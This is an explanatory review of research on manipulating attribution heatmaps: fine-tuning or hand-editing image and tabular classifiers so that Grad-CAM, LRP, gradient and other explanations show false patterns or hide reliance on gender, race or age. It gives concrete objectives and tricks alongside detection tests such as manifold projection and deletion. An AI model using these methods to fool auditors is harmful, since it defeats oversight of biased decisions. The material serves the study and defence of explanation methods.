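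That part can be large. The bound depends on the limit of 0.5, which applies in coordinates aligned with the manifold, and a step along one of these usually changes many pixels at once. Suppose the target gives every pixel a score of 0.5. Raising all pixels together makes the picture brighter, and a slightly brighter photograph is still realistic, so this target lies entirely along the manifold. If overall brightness doesn't affect the original classifier's output, it can't affect the manipulated model's output either, and the mean squared error can't fall below 0.25. The bound of 0.01 applies only after the target has been shrunk to scores of about 0.009, which makes it almost indistinguishable from a blank heatmap.

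So the developer can't reproduce a target that describes a realistic change to the image. This restriction matters little for a target unrelated to the images. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, note that a random pattern has only about √(d/D) of its length along the manifold, or 0.1 in our example. A simple drawing probably has somewhat more, because both simple drawings and realistic changes to a photograph tend to be smooth.

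Bordt and colleagues also measured how much of an ordinary classifier's gradient lies along the manifold. They generated 1,024-pixel images of handwritten digits from a model with exactly 10 dimensions, so they knew the manifold. On average, the part of the gradient along the manifold had 0.31 of the gradient's full length, compared with 0.1 for a random pattern. The squares of the parallel and perpendicular fractions add up to 1, so the part perpendicular to the manifold had about 0.95 of the full length. Most of a typical heatmap on these images therefore came from slopes that the developer could change without affecting any prediction on the manifold.

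### How many dimensions do images have?

Nobody knows d for real photographs, and estimates differ widely. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated d from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. They got 13 to 26 for CIFAR10 and 7 to 13 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, depending on how many neighbours they included. The assumed d of 30 is slightly above their highest estimate for CIFAR10.

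These figures may be much too low. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) trained a diffusion model, added a little noise to an image and recorded the directions in which the model pushed it back. Those directions lead off the manifold, so the number of remaining directions gives the manifold's dimension. Stanczuk and colleagues estimated 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. On artificial images known to have 100 dimensions, their method returned 98 and 100, while the nearest-neighbour method returned between 34 and 40.

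Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) explain in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* that distance-based estimates tend to be too low when there are many dimensions, because the nearest neighbours are no longer close. Estimates based on the angles between neighbours tend to be too high. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), eight methods applied to the same images of the digit 1 gave estimates from about 8 to 85. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) reports an average of about 130 for MNIST from another diffusion-based method, but the method's estimates for images depend strongly on the diffusion model's network architecture.

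An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so d/D could be from 0.01 to 0.19. If the estimates for CIFAR10 are too low by a similar factor, d would be around 300 and the bound about 0.1. The numerical guarantee would then be nearly useless, but at least 80% of the directions would still lead off the manifold for both datasets.

Real images do not lie exactly on the manifold. Storing brightness in 256 levels alone moves each value by about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the developer adds off-manifold slopes with a combined length of 10, this rounding changes the output by about 0.01. With a length of 1,000, it would change the output by about 1, enough to flip many predictions. As in the loan example, small departures from the manifold limit how steep the hidden slopes can be.

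### A "42" in every heatmap

For a neural network and a curved manifold, nobody can write down the function F explicitly. Anders and colleagues approximate it by training. They start from a copy of the original network and adjust its weights to minimise

Σₓ ‖g(x) − g̃(x)‖² + γ Σₓ ‖h̃(x) − t‖²

where x runs over the training images, g and g̃ are the outputs of the original and manipulated networks, h̃ is the manipulated network's heatmap and t is the target. The first term keeps the outputs the same and the second pulls the heatmaps towards the target. The weight γ, which they set to 4, determines how much the second term counts. Nothing in this formula mentions the manifold. Training is free to change the network anywhere, but changes to the outputs on real images are costly.

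The target for every image was the same picture of the number 42. The experiments used a small convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST (a set of small grey pictures of clothing) and the larger VGG16 network for CIFAR10. After training, "42" appeared in the heatmaps of test images that the network had not seen during the manipulation. The structural similarity between heatmap and target was about 0.8, on an index that compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical pictures.

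Anders and colleagues summarise the effect of manipulating the networks as a mean squared error of order 0.001 in the class probabilities and a change in accuracy of about 0.2 percent, but they report larger changes for CIFAR10 in their detailed results. The ranges below cover networks manipulated for four attribution methods: input gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LRP.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy after manipulation | Mean squared error of probabilities |
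|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97% | 98.84–98.96% | 0.0011–0.0013 |
| FashionMNIST | 94.72% | 94.48–94.68% | 0.00004–0.00015 |
| CIFAR10 | 92.47% | 91.53–92.08% | 0.0065–0.0093 |

The largest drop in accuracy, 0.94 percentage points, means at least 94 of the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images went from a correct to an incorrect prediction. The total number of changed predictions may be higher. The theorem guarantees exact agreement, so the drop comes from approximating F with a real network on real data. It is small enough that an auditor without the original model would have no reason to be suspicious.

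In the example heatmaps for FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, a single manipulated network gave misleading attributions under the input gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. A developer trying to mislead an auditor needs this transfer between methods if he doesn't know which one the auditor will use. The transfer to gradient times input is easy to understand because that method uses the same gradient.

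The theorem controls gradients only on the manifold, so its implications for Integrated Gradients are less clear. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) points out that the straight path from the baseline to the image runs outside the manifold. Predictions on real images place few constraints on the network there, which leaves room for manipulation, but the theorem does not establish how training at those images affects the rest of the path. Later experiments gave conflicting results on how easily a developer can make this method misleading. The evidence on LRP is also experimental, because the proof covers a variant with different propagation rules from those tested.

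A gradient heatmap showing "42" accurately describes the manipulated network's slopes, since a tiny change to the pixels under the digits would change the network's output. But the heatmap is misleading about how the network classifies real images, because images of trousers and coats both produce "42" while the network still tells them apart about as well as before. This makes the image experiments easier to interpret than cases where a heatmap shifts from one plausible feature to another.

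The image experiments don't establish whether the "42" would remain in a heatmap of the difference between two logits. All these heatmaps explain individual logits, and the training formula doesn't prevent the network from adding the same off-manifold slope to every logit. If the network did that, subtracting one logit from another would remove the "42". The theorem does allow manipulations that survive this subtraction, as the loan model's single score shows.

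### Where the change lies

If the manipulation works as the theorem describes, it should disappear when the off-manifold part of the gradient is removed. Anders and colleagues tested this by projecting each gradient onto the tangent space, the flat space of all directions along the manifold at that image. Two models that agree everywhere on the manifold must have the same projected gradient.

For the loan model, the projection removes the component in the direction (0, 0.4, −1) and leaves about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), both before and after the manipulation, so gender dominates again. The small original weight on income is now divided between income and taxes because their effects can't be separated using the data.

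For images, the tangent space has to be estimated, so on MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. After they projected the heatmaps onto this surface, those of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike and the "42" was largely gone. Projecting onto 30 arbitrary directions would have shrunk both heatmaps by about the same factor and left them roughly as different as before, so the similarity is good evidence that the change lay mainly off the manifold.

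A second experiment supports this. When new networks were trained to falsify the projected heatmaps, the heatmaps moved much less towards the target, even with γ raised from 4 to 9. We would expect this if the outputs on real images constrain the slopes along the manifold.

The nearest-neighbour method failed on CIFAR10 because an image's closest neighbours were pictures of other things, not slight variations of it. For each class, Anders and colleagues instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Small changes to the code produce small, realistic changes to the image, and these changes give the directions along the manifold. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs for 32 × 32 pixel images, and Anders and colleagues describe the same task for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging.

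The test also depends on how well the manifold is estimated. The proof that an autoencoder yields the right directions assumes perfect reconstruction, which real autoencoders don't achieve. The tester must also choose the number of directions. Using too few makes the projection discard slopes that the classifier uses on real images, while using too many lets some of the manipulation through. Anders and colleagues picked 30 for the smaller datasets because that was enough to reconstruct the images well, but the published estimates for MNIST range from 7 to 152.

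## Fine-tuning ImageNet classifiers to give false heatmaps

The networks trained to draw "42" worked on images no larger than 32 × 32 pixels. A year earlier, Heo and colleagues had used the same kind of training on standard ImageNet classifiers, which sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 classes. They called it adversarial model manipulation. It requires only a trained network, training images and a formula for the heatmaps the developer wants.

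### The objective and its four penalties

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network from its existing weights. Heo and colleagues start from the original weights w₀ and look for new weights w that minimise

L_C(w) + λ · L_F(w, w₀)

L_C is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the ImageNet training set. L_F is a penalty that shrinks as the heatmaps approach what the developer wants, and λ determines how much it counts. Reducing the penalty requires calculating how each weight affects the heatmap. Heatmaps come from a backward pass through the network, so the training procedure treats that pass as a continuation of the forward calculation and differentiates through both.

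Anders and colleagues kept the manipulated network's outputs close to the original's. The loss L_C, by contrast, depends only on the correct labels, so it protects accuracy but not fidelity to the original network. The manipulated network can therefore make different mistakes from the original without increasing L_C.

The penalty takes one of four forms. The location penalty moves relevance to a fixed part of the picture:

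(1/d) Σⱼ (hⱼ − mⱼ)²

Here d is the number of cells in the heatmap, hⱼ is the score of cell j, and mⱼ is 1 where the developer wants high relevance and 0 elsewhere. In the experiments, m was 1 in a frame around the edge of the picture whose thickness was one seventh of the picture's width.

The top-k penalty is the sum of |hⱼ| over the cells whose scores were in the top k percent of the original heatmap. It removes relevance from those cells without specifying where the relevance should go.

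The centre-of-mass penalty is the negative of the distance between the new heatmap's centre of mass and the original's, so training pushes the two centres apart. In one dimension, a heatmap's centre is C = Σⱼ j·hⱼ / Σⱼ hⱼ, where hⱼ is the heatmap's value at position j.

The swap exchanges the explanations of two classes. For elephants and fire trucks, its penalty is proportional to

‖h_elephant(w) − h_truck(w₀)‖² + ‖h_truck(w) − h_elephant(w₀)‖²

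The goal is to make the heatmap for "African elephant" look like the original one for "fire truck", and vice versa. An auditor who asks where the network sees an elephant would then see a fire truck highlighted. This is worse than a heatmap that shows an uninformative frame, because it looks like a reasonable explanation of a mistake.

The swap requires pictures that contain both objects. Heo and colleagues made 1,300 composites, each a 2 × 2 block of two elephant photographs and two fire-truck photographs, and varied the arrangement so that the network could not memorise positions. They trained on 1,100 composites and tested on the other 200. They still computed the classification loss on ordinary ImageNet images, and describe this as the key to preserving accuracy.

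They fine-tuned each of three networks (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) to give false heatmaps under either Grad-CAM or LRP. They computed the LRP heatmaps near the end of the network, as Grad-CAM does, rather than at the pixel level, because the coarser heatmaps were easier to manipulate. "LRP" below means this version.

### What counts as success

The fooling success rate is the share of test images whose heatmap passes a threshold. For the first three penalties, the test images were 10,000 random photographs from the ImageNet validation set, which the networks had not seen in training. For the swap, they were the 200 remaining composites.

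| Penalty | Measurement on each image | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Mean squared distance from the frame | At most 0.2 |
| Top-k | Scores left on the originally highest-ranked cells | At most 0.3 |
| Centre of mass | Shift of the centre, divided by the image's diagonal | At least 0.1 |
| Swap | Correlation with the other class's original heatmap, minus correlation with the class's own | At least 0.5 |

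The correlation is Spearman's, which compares the order of the scores and ignores their size. If the new elephant heatmap has a correlation of 0.7 with the original fire-truck heatmap and 0.1 with the original elephant heatmap, the difference is 0.6 and the swap succeeds.

Heo and colleagues chose the thresholds by watching heatmaps change during fine-tuning and judging when they looked wrong enough. Some of the thresholds are lenient. The frame covers 49% of the picture, so a uniform heatmap can't score below 0.25 on the location test. A heatmap with a value of 1 throughout the frame and 0.6 everywhere inside it scores 0.18 and passes, although much of its relevance is still on the object. For an image 224 pixels wide, the centre of mass needs to move only about 16 pixels across and 16 down to pass. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper would have preferred a direct comparison of the heatmaps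 before and after manipulation.

The table gives success rates in percent when the auditor uses the method the network was trained against. The two figures for the swap are for elephants and fire trucks.

| Penalty | Method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Location | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
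| Top-k | LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Centre of mass | LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Swap | Grad-CAM | 1.0 / 70.0 | 76.0 / 87.5 | 4.0 / 0.0 |
| Swap | LRP | 94.5 / 95.0 | 34.0 / 31.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Making a heatmap uninformative was possible on all three networks, and Grad-CAM was an easy target throughout.

Replacing one specific explanation with another was much less reliable. With LRP, the swap worked on about 95% of the composites for VGG19, about a third for ResNet50 and none for DenseNet121. With Grad-CAM on VGG19, the fire-truck heatmap usually moved to the elephants, but the elephant heatmap almost never moved to the fire trucks. Heo and colleagues suspect that these differences are related to the network's complexity, but three networks are too few to establish this. They also note that the threshold for a swap is strict. In their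 DenseNet121 examples, relevance spread over both objects, which makes a heatmap less useful but does not count as a swap.

The swap has only been shown for one pair of classes, and the composites don't look like photographs of real scenes. The same reviewer suggested filtering an existing dataset for natural pictures that contain both objects. (Such pictures do exist. Heo and colleagues illustrate their method with a photograph of a circus elephant pulling a fire truck.)

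### The cost in accuracy

Heo and colleagues report that the manipulated networks lose around 2 percentage points of top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the network ranks the correct class first) and around 1 point of top-5 accuracy (the share for which the correct class is among the first five). In their detailed results for 24 manipulated networks, the average top-1 loss is about 1.6 points, but six networks lose more than 2 points. ResNet50 with the location penalty on LRP loses the most, falling from 76.1% to 73.0%.

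A 3.1-point drop in accuracy means 1,550 more errors on the 50,000 validation images, and the number of changed predictions could be much larger. The swap on ResNet50 with Grad-CAM reduced top-1 accuracy the least, by 0.2 points.

For the swap, Heo and colleagues checked elephants and fire trucks separately and concluded that the drop in accuracy was spread over all 1,000 classes, rather than coming from confusion about these two. This is less clear for VGG19 with LRP, where the swap worked best and we would therefore most expect a side effect. Its accuracy on fire trucks fell from 94% to 78%, or from 47 to 39 of the 50 validation images. Some of that could be chance, but it is the largest of the twelve changes they report for these two classes.

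### Transfer between LRP and Grad-CAM

The next table gives success rates in percent when the auditor uses the method that the network was not trained against.

| Penalty | Trained against → tested with | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | LRP → Grad-CAM | 0.8 | 42.1 | 35.7 |
| Location | Grad-CAM → LRP | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Top-k | LRP → Grad-CAM | 31.5 | 46.3 | 62.3 |
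| Top-k | Grad-CAM → LRP | 30.9 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Centre of mass | LRP → Grad-CAM | 49.9 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM → LRP | 66.3 | 0.8 | 21.8 |
| Swap | LRP → Grad-CAM | 96.5 / 96.5 | 90.5 / 75.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Swap | Grad-CAM → LRP | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Training against LRP often misleads Grad-CAM too, while training against Grad-CAM rarely misleads LRP. For the first three penalties, this difference appears only on ResNet50 and DenseNet121. On VGG19, transfer is about equal in both directions, or slightly better from Grad-CAM to LRP. Oddly, with the swap on ResNet50, training against LRP misled Grad-CAM far more often than it misled LRP itself.

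Heo and colleagues attribute the transfer to all these methods depending on gradients in some form, but they do not explain the asymmetry. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero. A network trained against Grad-CAM can satisfy the location penalty by giving the object a strongly negative score, which Grad-CAM displays as zero. LRP displays the negative score itself, which is far from the target of zero, so the image counts as a failure. A network trained against LRP has to bring the object's score close to zero, which also counts as a success under Grad-CAM. If this is right, some of the LRP heatmaps counted as failures are also badly distorted, and the table understates the transfer.

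Gradient heatmaps, computed at the same late layer, passed the test on 67% to 88% of images after location training against LRP. After location training against Grad-CAM, they passed on 92% of images for DenseNet121 but on none for VGG19 or ResNet50. The published tables don't give success rates for the original networks, so DenseNet121's gradient heatmaps may have been close to the frame before location training.

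### The deletion test

A heatmap that highlights the frame might be correct, because fine-tuning could have taught the network to rely on the edges of photographs, which often contain useful background. Grad-CAM shows where the evidence is in the last convolutional layer, and each cell of that layer receives information from a large part of the picture. A network could in principle carry information about an elephant in the centre to cells at the border. The heatmap would then accurately show where the evidence is in that layer, but not which pixels it came from.

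To find out which pixels the network uses, Heo and colleagues deleted them. The method comes from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They divide the picture into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and rank the patches by their relevance in the heatmap. Starting with the highest-ranked patch, they replace one patch after another with random pixel values and record the network's score f for the class each time. If x₀ is the intact picture and x_k is the picture after k deletions, the result after L deletions is

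AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σ_{k=0}^{L} [f(x₀) − f(x_k)]

averaged over many pictures. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a high value means that the heatmap found patches the network needs. Suppose the score is 10 at first and two deletions reduce it to 4 and then 2. The AOPC is (0 + 6 + 8)/3, or about 4.7. If the heatmap had picked unimportant patches and the score had fallen only to 9 and then 8, the AOPC would be 1. The test uses the heatmap purely as a ranking, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes, so the size of the scores doesn't matter.

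Heo and colleagues applied the test to DenseNet121 before and after top-k manipulation of its Grad-CAM heatmaps, using 10,000 validation images. They deleted pixels from each image in three orders, one based on the original network's heatmap, one based on the manipulated network's heatmap and one random. They measured how both networks responded to each order.

When pixels were deleted in the original heatmap's order, the two networks' score curves were almost identical. The original heatmap was therefore still a good guide to the pixels that affected the manipulated network's score, and those pixels mattered about as much as they had in the original network. When pixels were deleted in the manipulated heatmap's order, both networks' scores fell much more slowly, even more slowly than with random deletion. This means the manipulated heatmap highlighted pixels that had little effect on the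 manipulated network's score.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the heatmaps are false and not just different, because the original heatmap works equally well for both networks. A ranking worse than random would not be enough by itself, since Samek and colleagues found that gradient heatmaps of an unmanipulated scene classifier also did worse than random on one of their three datasets.

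The result covers only one network, one penalty and one attribution method. A clear result was also most likely for this combination, because the top-k penalty explicitly moves the most important regions down the ranking. Fine-tuning with the location penalty could have had a larger effect on what the network relies on, especially for ResNet50, where it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Images with patches of random noise are also unlike the training data, so a network's outputs on them can be erratic, but that seems unlikely to explain why the two networks' curves agree so closely.

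### Noise, further training and SmoothGrad

Small random changes to an image can expose an attack on the input, because such attacks often depend on a precise pattern of pixels. Heo and colleagues ran a similar test on weights, adding increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the original ResNet50 and to the one manipulated with the location penalty on LRP. The accuracy of both networks declined similarly, and the fooling success rates did not change radically. The manipulation therefore doesn't depend on precise weight values, and an auditor would not detect or remove it by adding noise.

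However, noise is a weak test of whether the false heatmaps are permanent. A NeurIPS reviewer of Heo and colleagues' paper asked whether they would survive further training with the ordinary objective on the original data. The manipulated networks had lost some accuracy, so this training would have errors to correct, and correcting them might also restore the original heatmaps. The published experiments don't show whether it would.

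Adversarial training did not prevent the manipulation. Heo and colleagues trained a ResNet50 adversarially, then added the location penalty on Grad-CAM while continuing that training. The heatmaps moved to the frame, while accuracy on both clean and attacked images held steady. Adversarially trained networks tend to have more orderly gradients than ordinary ones, but evidently a developer can still change their Grad-CAM heatmaps on purpose. The evidence that the heatmaps moved is a set of examples, not a success rate.

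SmoothGrad heatmaps were harder to falsify. Heo and colleagues applied the location penalty to the input gradients of VGG19 and examined the SmoothGrad heatmaps during training. The heatmaps became convincingly false only after the network's top-5 accuracy had fallen by around 10 points, about ten times the usual drop. The researchers suggest that a gradient at a single point is easy to change, while SmoothGrad's averaging means the developer has to change the function over a wider region.

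But the penalty targeted the plain input gradient, so this tested whether the manipulation transfers to SmoothGrad. A developer who expected SmoothGrad to be used could include it in the penalty. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) also reports much better transfer. Its models learned to produce input gradients that highlight the top-left corner of every image, and they were as accurate as models trained on the classification loss alone. Although the training targeted only input gradients, the models' SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM heatmaps also became uninterpretable. One of the datasets was a harder version of the MNIST digits, which is still a much easier task than ImageNet and may leave a network more spare capacity.

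### Editing the weights by hand

Grad-CAM heatmaps can be falsified without any training. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) added one feature map to the 512 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. They set it to 100 at every position for every image, connected it to the next layer with large weights, and adjusted that layer's biases to cancel its contribution exactly.

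The extra map therefore has a large gradient, which Grad-CAM uses as its weight, even though the map is the same for every picture. This large weight times the map's large constant value outweighs the other 512 maps, so every heatmap comes out flat. In a second version, the extra map contained a smiley face, which appeared in every heatmap.

Both edited networks compute the same function as the original for every input. Measured accuracy changed from 71.592% to 71.594%, which Viering and colleagues attribute to rounding. So Grad-CAM, like LRP, can give different heatmaps for networks with identical outputs. Input gradients would not change, so an auditor who also computed them would not see the smiley there.

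A heatmap that is the same for every picture looks suspicious, so in a third version Viering and colleagues filled the extra map with the output of a small random network, which varies from picture to picture. To give this map a large gradient, they added a sawtooth function of the map to the logits. The sawtooth never exceeds 0.01 but has a slope of 100, much like the fast wave that Srinivas and Fleuret added to the loss. Because every logit receives the same amount, the class probabilities do not change.

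Anyone who inspects the code or a diagram of the network can spot the added parts. Fine-tuning reduces accuracy more but doesn't change the architecture, so there are no added parts to find.

### Later extensions

In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) repeated the location experiment on four ImageNet networks, including the more recent ConvNeXt-Tiny. They sized the target frame so that relevance would be about as spread out as in the heatmaps of some models trained with human guidance. One pass through the training data was enough and took five hours per network on a single GPU.

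They then compared ordinary Grad-CAM with a version that explains the class's logit minus the average of all the other logits. On unmanipulated networks, the two gave practically the same heatmaps. The table shows how much manipulation changed the heatmaps, as a mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1, for 5,000 validation images.

| Explained output | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
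|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Logit minus average of the others | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |

On three of the four networks, the subtraction removed between 55% and 84% of the change. This suggests that fine-tuning produced something close to the common shift (adding the same function to every logit), although nobody designed it to. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the subtraction didn't reduce the change at all, so that network must have changed in some other way.

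The subtraction is an easy precaution, but the fine-tuning targeted ordinary heatmaps. A developer could include the logit difference in the penalty, and under the theorem of Anders and colleagues, manipulations can survive the subtraction. Piland and colleagues also rejected deletion tests as unsuitable for measuring resistance to this kind of manipulation. Their figures therefore measure how far the heatmaps moved but not whether the networks still relied on the same pixels.

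Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, extended model manipulation to networks designed to be interpretable. ProtoViT classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, called prototypes, and the closest matches serve as the explanation. Baniecki and Biecek replaced each prototype with the piece of a car photograph that had the most similar internal representation, and then fine-tuned the network. In one resulting explanation, the main reason given for recognising a least auklet was that its eye resembled a car's headlight. The best network still identified 85.7% of the birds correctly, down from 87.2%, but the smallest network fell from 84.5% to 77.8%.

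Unlike the false Grad-CAM heatmaps, this explanation accurately describes the calculation, because the network does compare the eye with the headlight. The explanation is still useless, because similarity inside the network has little to do with what people would call similar. An auditor would easily spot the headlight, but Baniecki and Biecek warn that the substitution could be hard to notice when the explanation shows only small patches.

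A biased income model motivated Heo and colleagues' work, but their experiments used images of elephants, fire trucks and birds. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer considered this a significant weakness, pointing out that parole and credit decisions don't use such image networks and that both attacks and defences would be quite different there. The meta-reviewer still recommended the paper, as a "teaser" that had yet to be proved.

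## Training a classifier to hide its use of gender, race or age

The meta-reviewer had wanted experiments on the kind of data that banks and courts use, and these appeared soon afterwards. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) trained networks on tables of personal records and then retrained them to lower the attribution of one protected feature. Heo, Joo and Moon had shifted whole heatmaps. Here the developer has the simpler goal of making gender, race or age look unimportant.

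### A penalty on one column

The developer starts from a trained network and continues training it to minimise

L + (α/n) Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼ|

L is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, n is the number of people in the training data, and xᵢⱼ is person i's value for the protected feature j. The second term is large if a tiny change in the recorded gender would change the loss. Dimanov and colleagues trained for 100 steps with α = 3, after trying values from 0.00001 to 100,000 on one dataset. The smallest values had no noticeable effect, and the largest produced a network that gave everyone the same output regardless of their features.

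They penalised the gradient of the loss rather than of a logit because the loss also depends on the other classes, which they thought might help the manipulation transfer to other attribution methods. Using the loss also prevents the network from satisfying the penalty by shifting every logit by the same amount.

The network could lower the penalty just by becoming more confident, because loss gradients shrink when a network is confident. But with two classes, this would shrink every feature's gradient by the same factor, so it would not change gender's rank among the features, which Dimanov and colleagues used to measure success.

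The stated aim was for the new network to give nearly the same output as the old one for every person. As in the ImageNet experiments, the formula does not enforce this.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) had earlier used the same kind of penalty to stop networks from relying on features that an expert had marked as irrelevant. One experiment put a small grey patch in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The patch's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network learned to use the patch, and scored 99.6% in training but 55% in testing. Penalising the gradients at the patch solved this problem, so the network must have stopped relying on it. This kind of penalty can therefore remove a model's dependence on a feature, not just hide it.

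### Flat at both values, with a step in between

Suppose a loan model adds the following term to an applicant's approval logit, where g is 0 for women and 1 for men:

s(g) = 2 / (1 + exp(−40(g − 0.5)))

This term is almost 0 for women and 2 for men, a difference large enough to decide many applications. Its slope is about 0.0000002 at g = 0 and g = 1, so the input gradient for gender is negligible for every real applicant. Almost all of the rise happens around g = 0.5, where the slope reaches 20.

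The difference between the outputs for men and women equals the average slope between gender values 0 and 1, but the penalty applies only at those two values. No applicants fall in between, so neither the penalty nor the classification loss directly affects the network there. This is a simple case of the freedom that Anders and colleagues proved exists in general, because a gender of 0.5 lies off the data manifold.

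The step can be gradual. The curve 2(3g² − 2g³) also rises from 0 to 2 and is exactly flat at both ends, but its slope never exceeds 3, compared with 2 for a straight line between the same points. A limit on curvature that rules out a fast wave would therefore allow this step.

Hiding the use of a feature is harder when the feature has many values. To hide that it treats old and young people differently, a network needs an output shaped like a staircase, flat at every recorded age and rising between ages. The grey patches used by Ross and colleagues came in ten shades, which may be one reason why their penalty made the network actually stop using the patches.

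This training cannot hide the use of gender in a network with no hidden layers. The network's logits are linear in its inputs, so the slope for gender is the same everywhere, and the penalty can only shrink gender's weight.

For larger networks, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, show that training can produce the hidden kind of dependence unintentionally. They trained a small network on points with two features and penalised its slope with respect to the second. The penalty made the boundary between the classes vertical at every training point, but the boundary curved in between, so the second feature still affected predictions. The boundary straightened only when they also strongly penalised large weights, which made the whole function smoother.

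### The effect on six attribution methods

Dimanov and colleagues used four datasets: Adult (predicting whether someone earns over $50,000), German Credit, Bank (from a marketing campaign) and COMPAS. They tried to hide ten features in all, including age in each dataset. For each feature, they trained networks with 0 to 9 hidden layers of 100 units, starting from ten different sets of random weights.

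They then ranked the features for each person with six attribution methods: the input gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME, guided backpropagation and Expected Gradients. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Expected Gradients approximates Shapley values by averaging Integrated Gradients over many baselines taken from real records.

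The table shows the results for gender on the Adult training data, for networks with five hidden layers. Rank 0 is the most important feature and rank 13 the least. The counts are averages over the ten starting points, so they are not whole numbers.

| Method | Average rank of gender, before → after | People with gender in the top five, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 6.6 → 12.6 | 1,984.7 → 0.1 |
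| Gradient times input | 4.3 → 11.5 | 4,485.0 → 3.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.9 → 11.4 | 4,510.5 → 5.3 |
| LIME | 4.4 → 10.6 | 4,029.1 → 28.6 |
| Expected Gradients | 4.5 → 12.0 | 3,821.1 → 0.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 → 12.6 | 2,904.2 → 0.0 |

An auditor using any of these methods would conclude that gender hardly matters. The manipulation also worked on people outside the training data. The average penalty for gender on the Adult dataset was 0.110 for the training records and 0.111 for the test records.

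Gender was not an especially prominent feature to begin with. Gradient times input ranked it first for only about 63 people and in the top five for 4,485.

The success against LIME, Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients is surprising if the network hides gender behind a step, because a step should not fool these methods. In the loan model above, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of g = 0 follows the path from 0 to 1 for every man and gives gender its full score of 2. If half the applicants are men, Shapley values give gender +1 for men and −1 for women. Many of LIME's noisy copies also land on the other side of the step. All three methods compare outputs at well-separated values of gender, so flattening the slope at 0 and 1 doesn't hide gender's effect.

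The simplest explanation is that the retrained networks used gender less, but gender's rank also depends on the scores of the other features. If retraining made those scores much larger, gender could fall to the bottom of the list while its own effect stayed the same, as happened in the loan model with the redundant tax column.

### How many decisions changed

Dimanov and colleagues describe the change in accuracy as small. The following results are averages over all ten network depths on test data, and the ranges cover the protected features in each dataset.

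| Dataset | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 2.2–2.3 | 7.4–7.5% |
| Adult | 2.7–3.1 | 10.3–10.7% |
| COMPAS | 2.7–3.2 | 18.4–19.0% |
| German Credit | 4.2–5.8 | 15.9–17.7% |

On the COMPAS training data, up to 19.8% of predictions changed. The German Credit results varied so much between networks that the averages mean little. For age, the standard deviation of the accuracy loss was 6.6 points, more than the average loss.

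A developer or auditor might overlook an accuracy loss of 2 to 3 points, even though far more predictions changed. With two classes, every changed prediction turns a correct answer into a wrong one or the reverse. When the target was race on COMPAS, 18.4% of predictions changed and accuracy fell by 2.7 points. About 10.5% of defendants must therefore have gone from a correct prediction to a wrong one, and about 7.8% from wrong to correct.

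Whether 18% is a lot depends on how often models of reoffending disagree when nobody manipulates them, which can be often. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, searched for the linear classifier that disagreed most with the best one on COMPAS while being at most 1% less accurate. It gave different predictions for over 17% of people. But they were deliberately looking for disagreement, and Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that similarly accurate models can agree far more often than the theoretical worst case suggests.

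So the retrained COMPAS networks differ from the originals about as much as the most divergent linear model that Marx and colleagues could find, but they lose more accuracy. It would be more direct to compare them with two ordinary networks trained from different random weights. Dimanov and colleagues trained ten such networks for each setting but don't report how often the networks' predictions differed.

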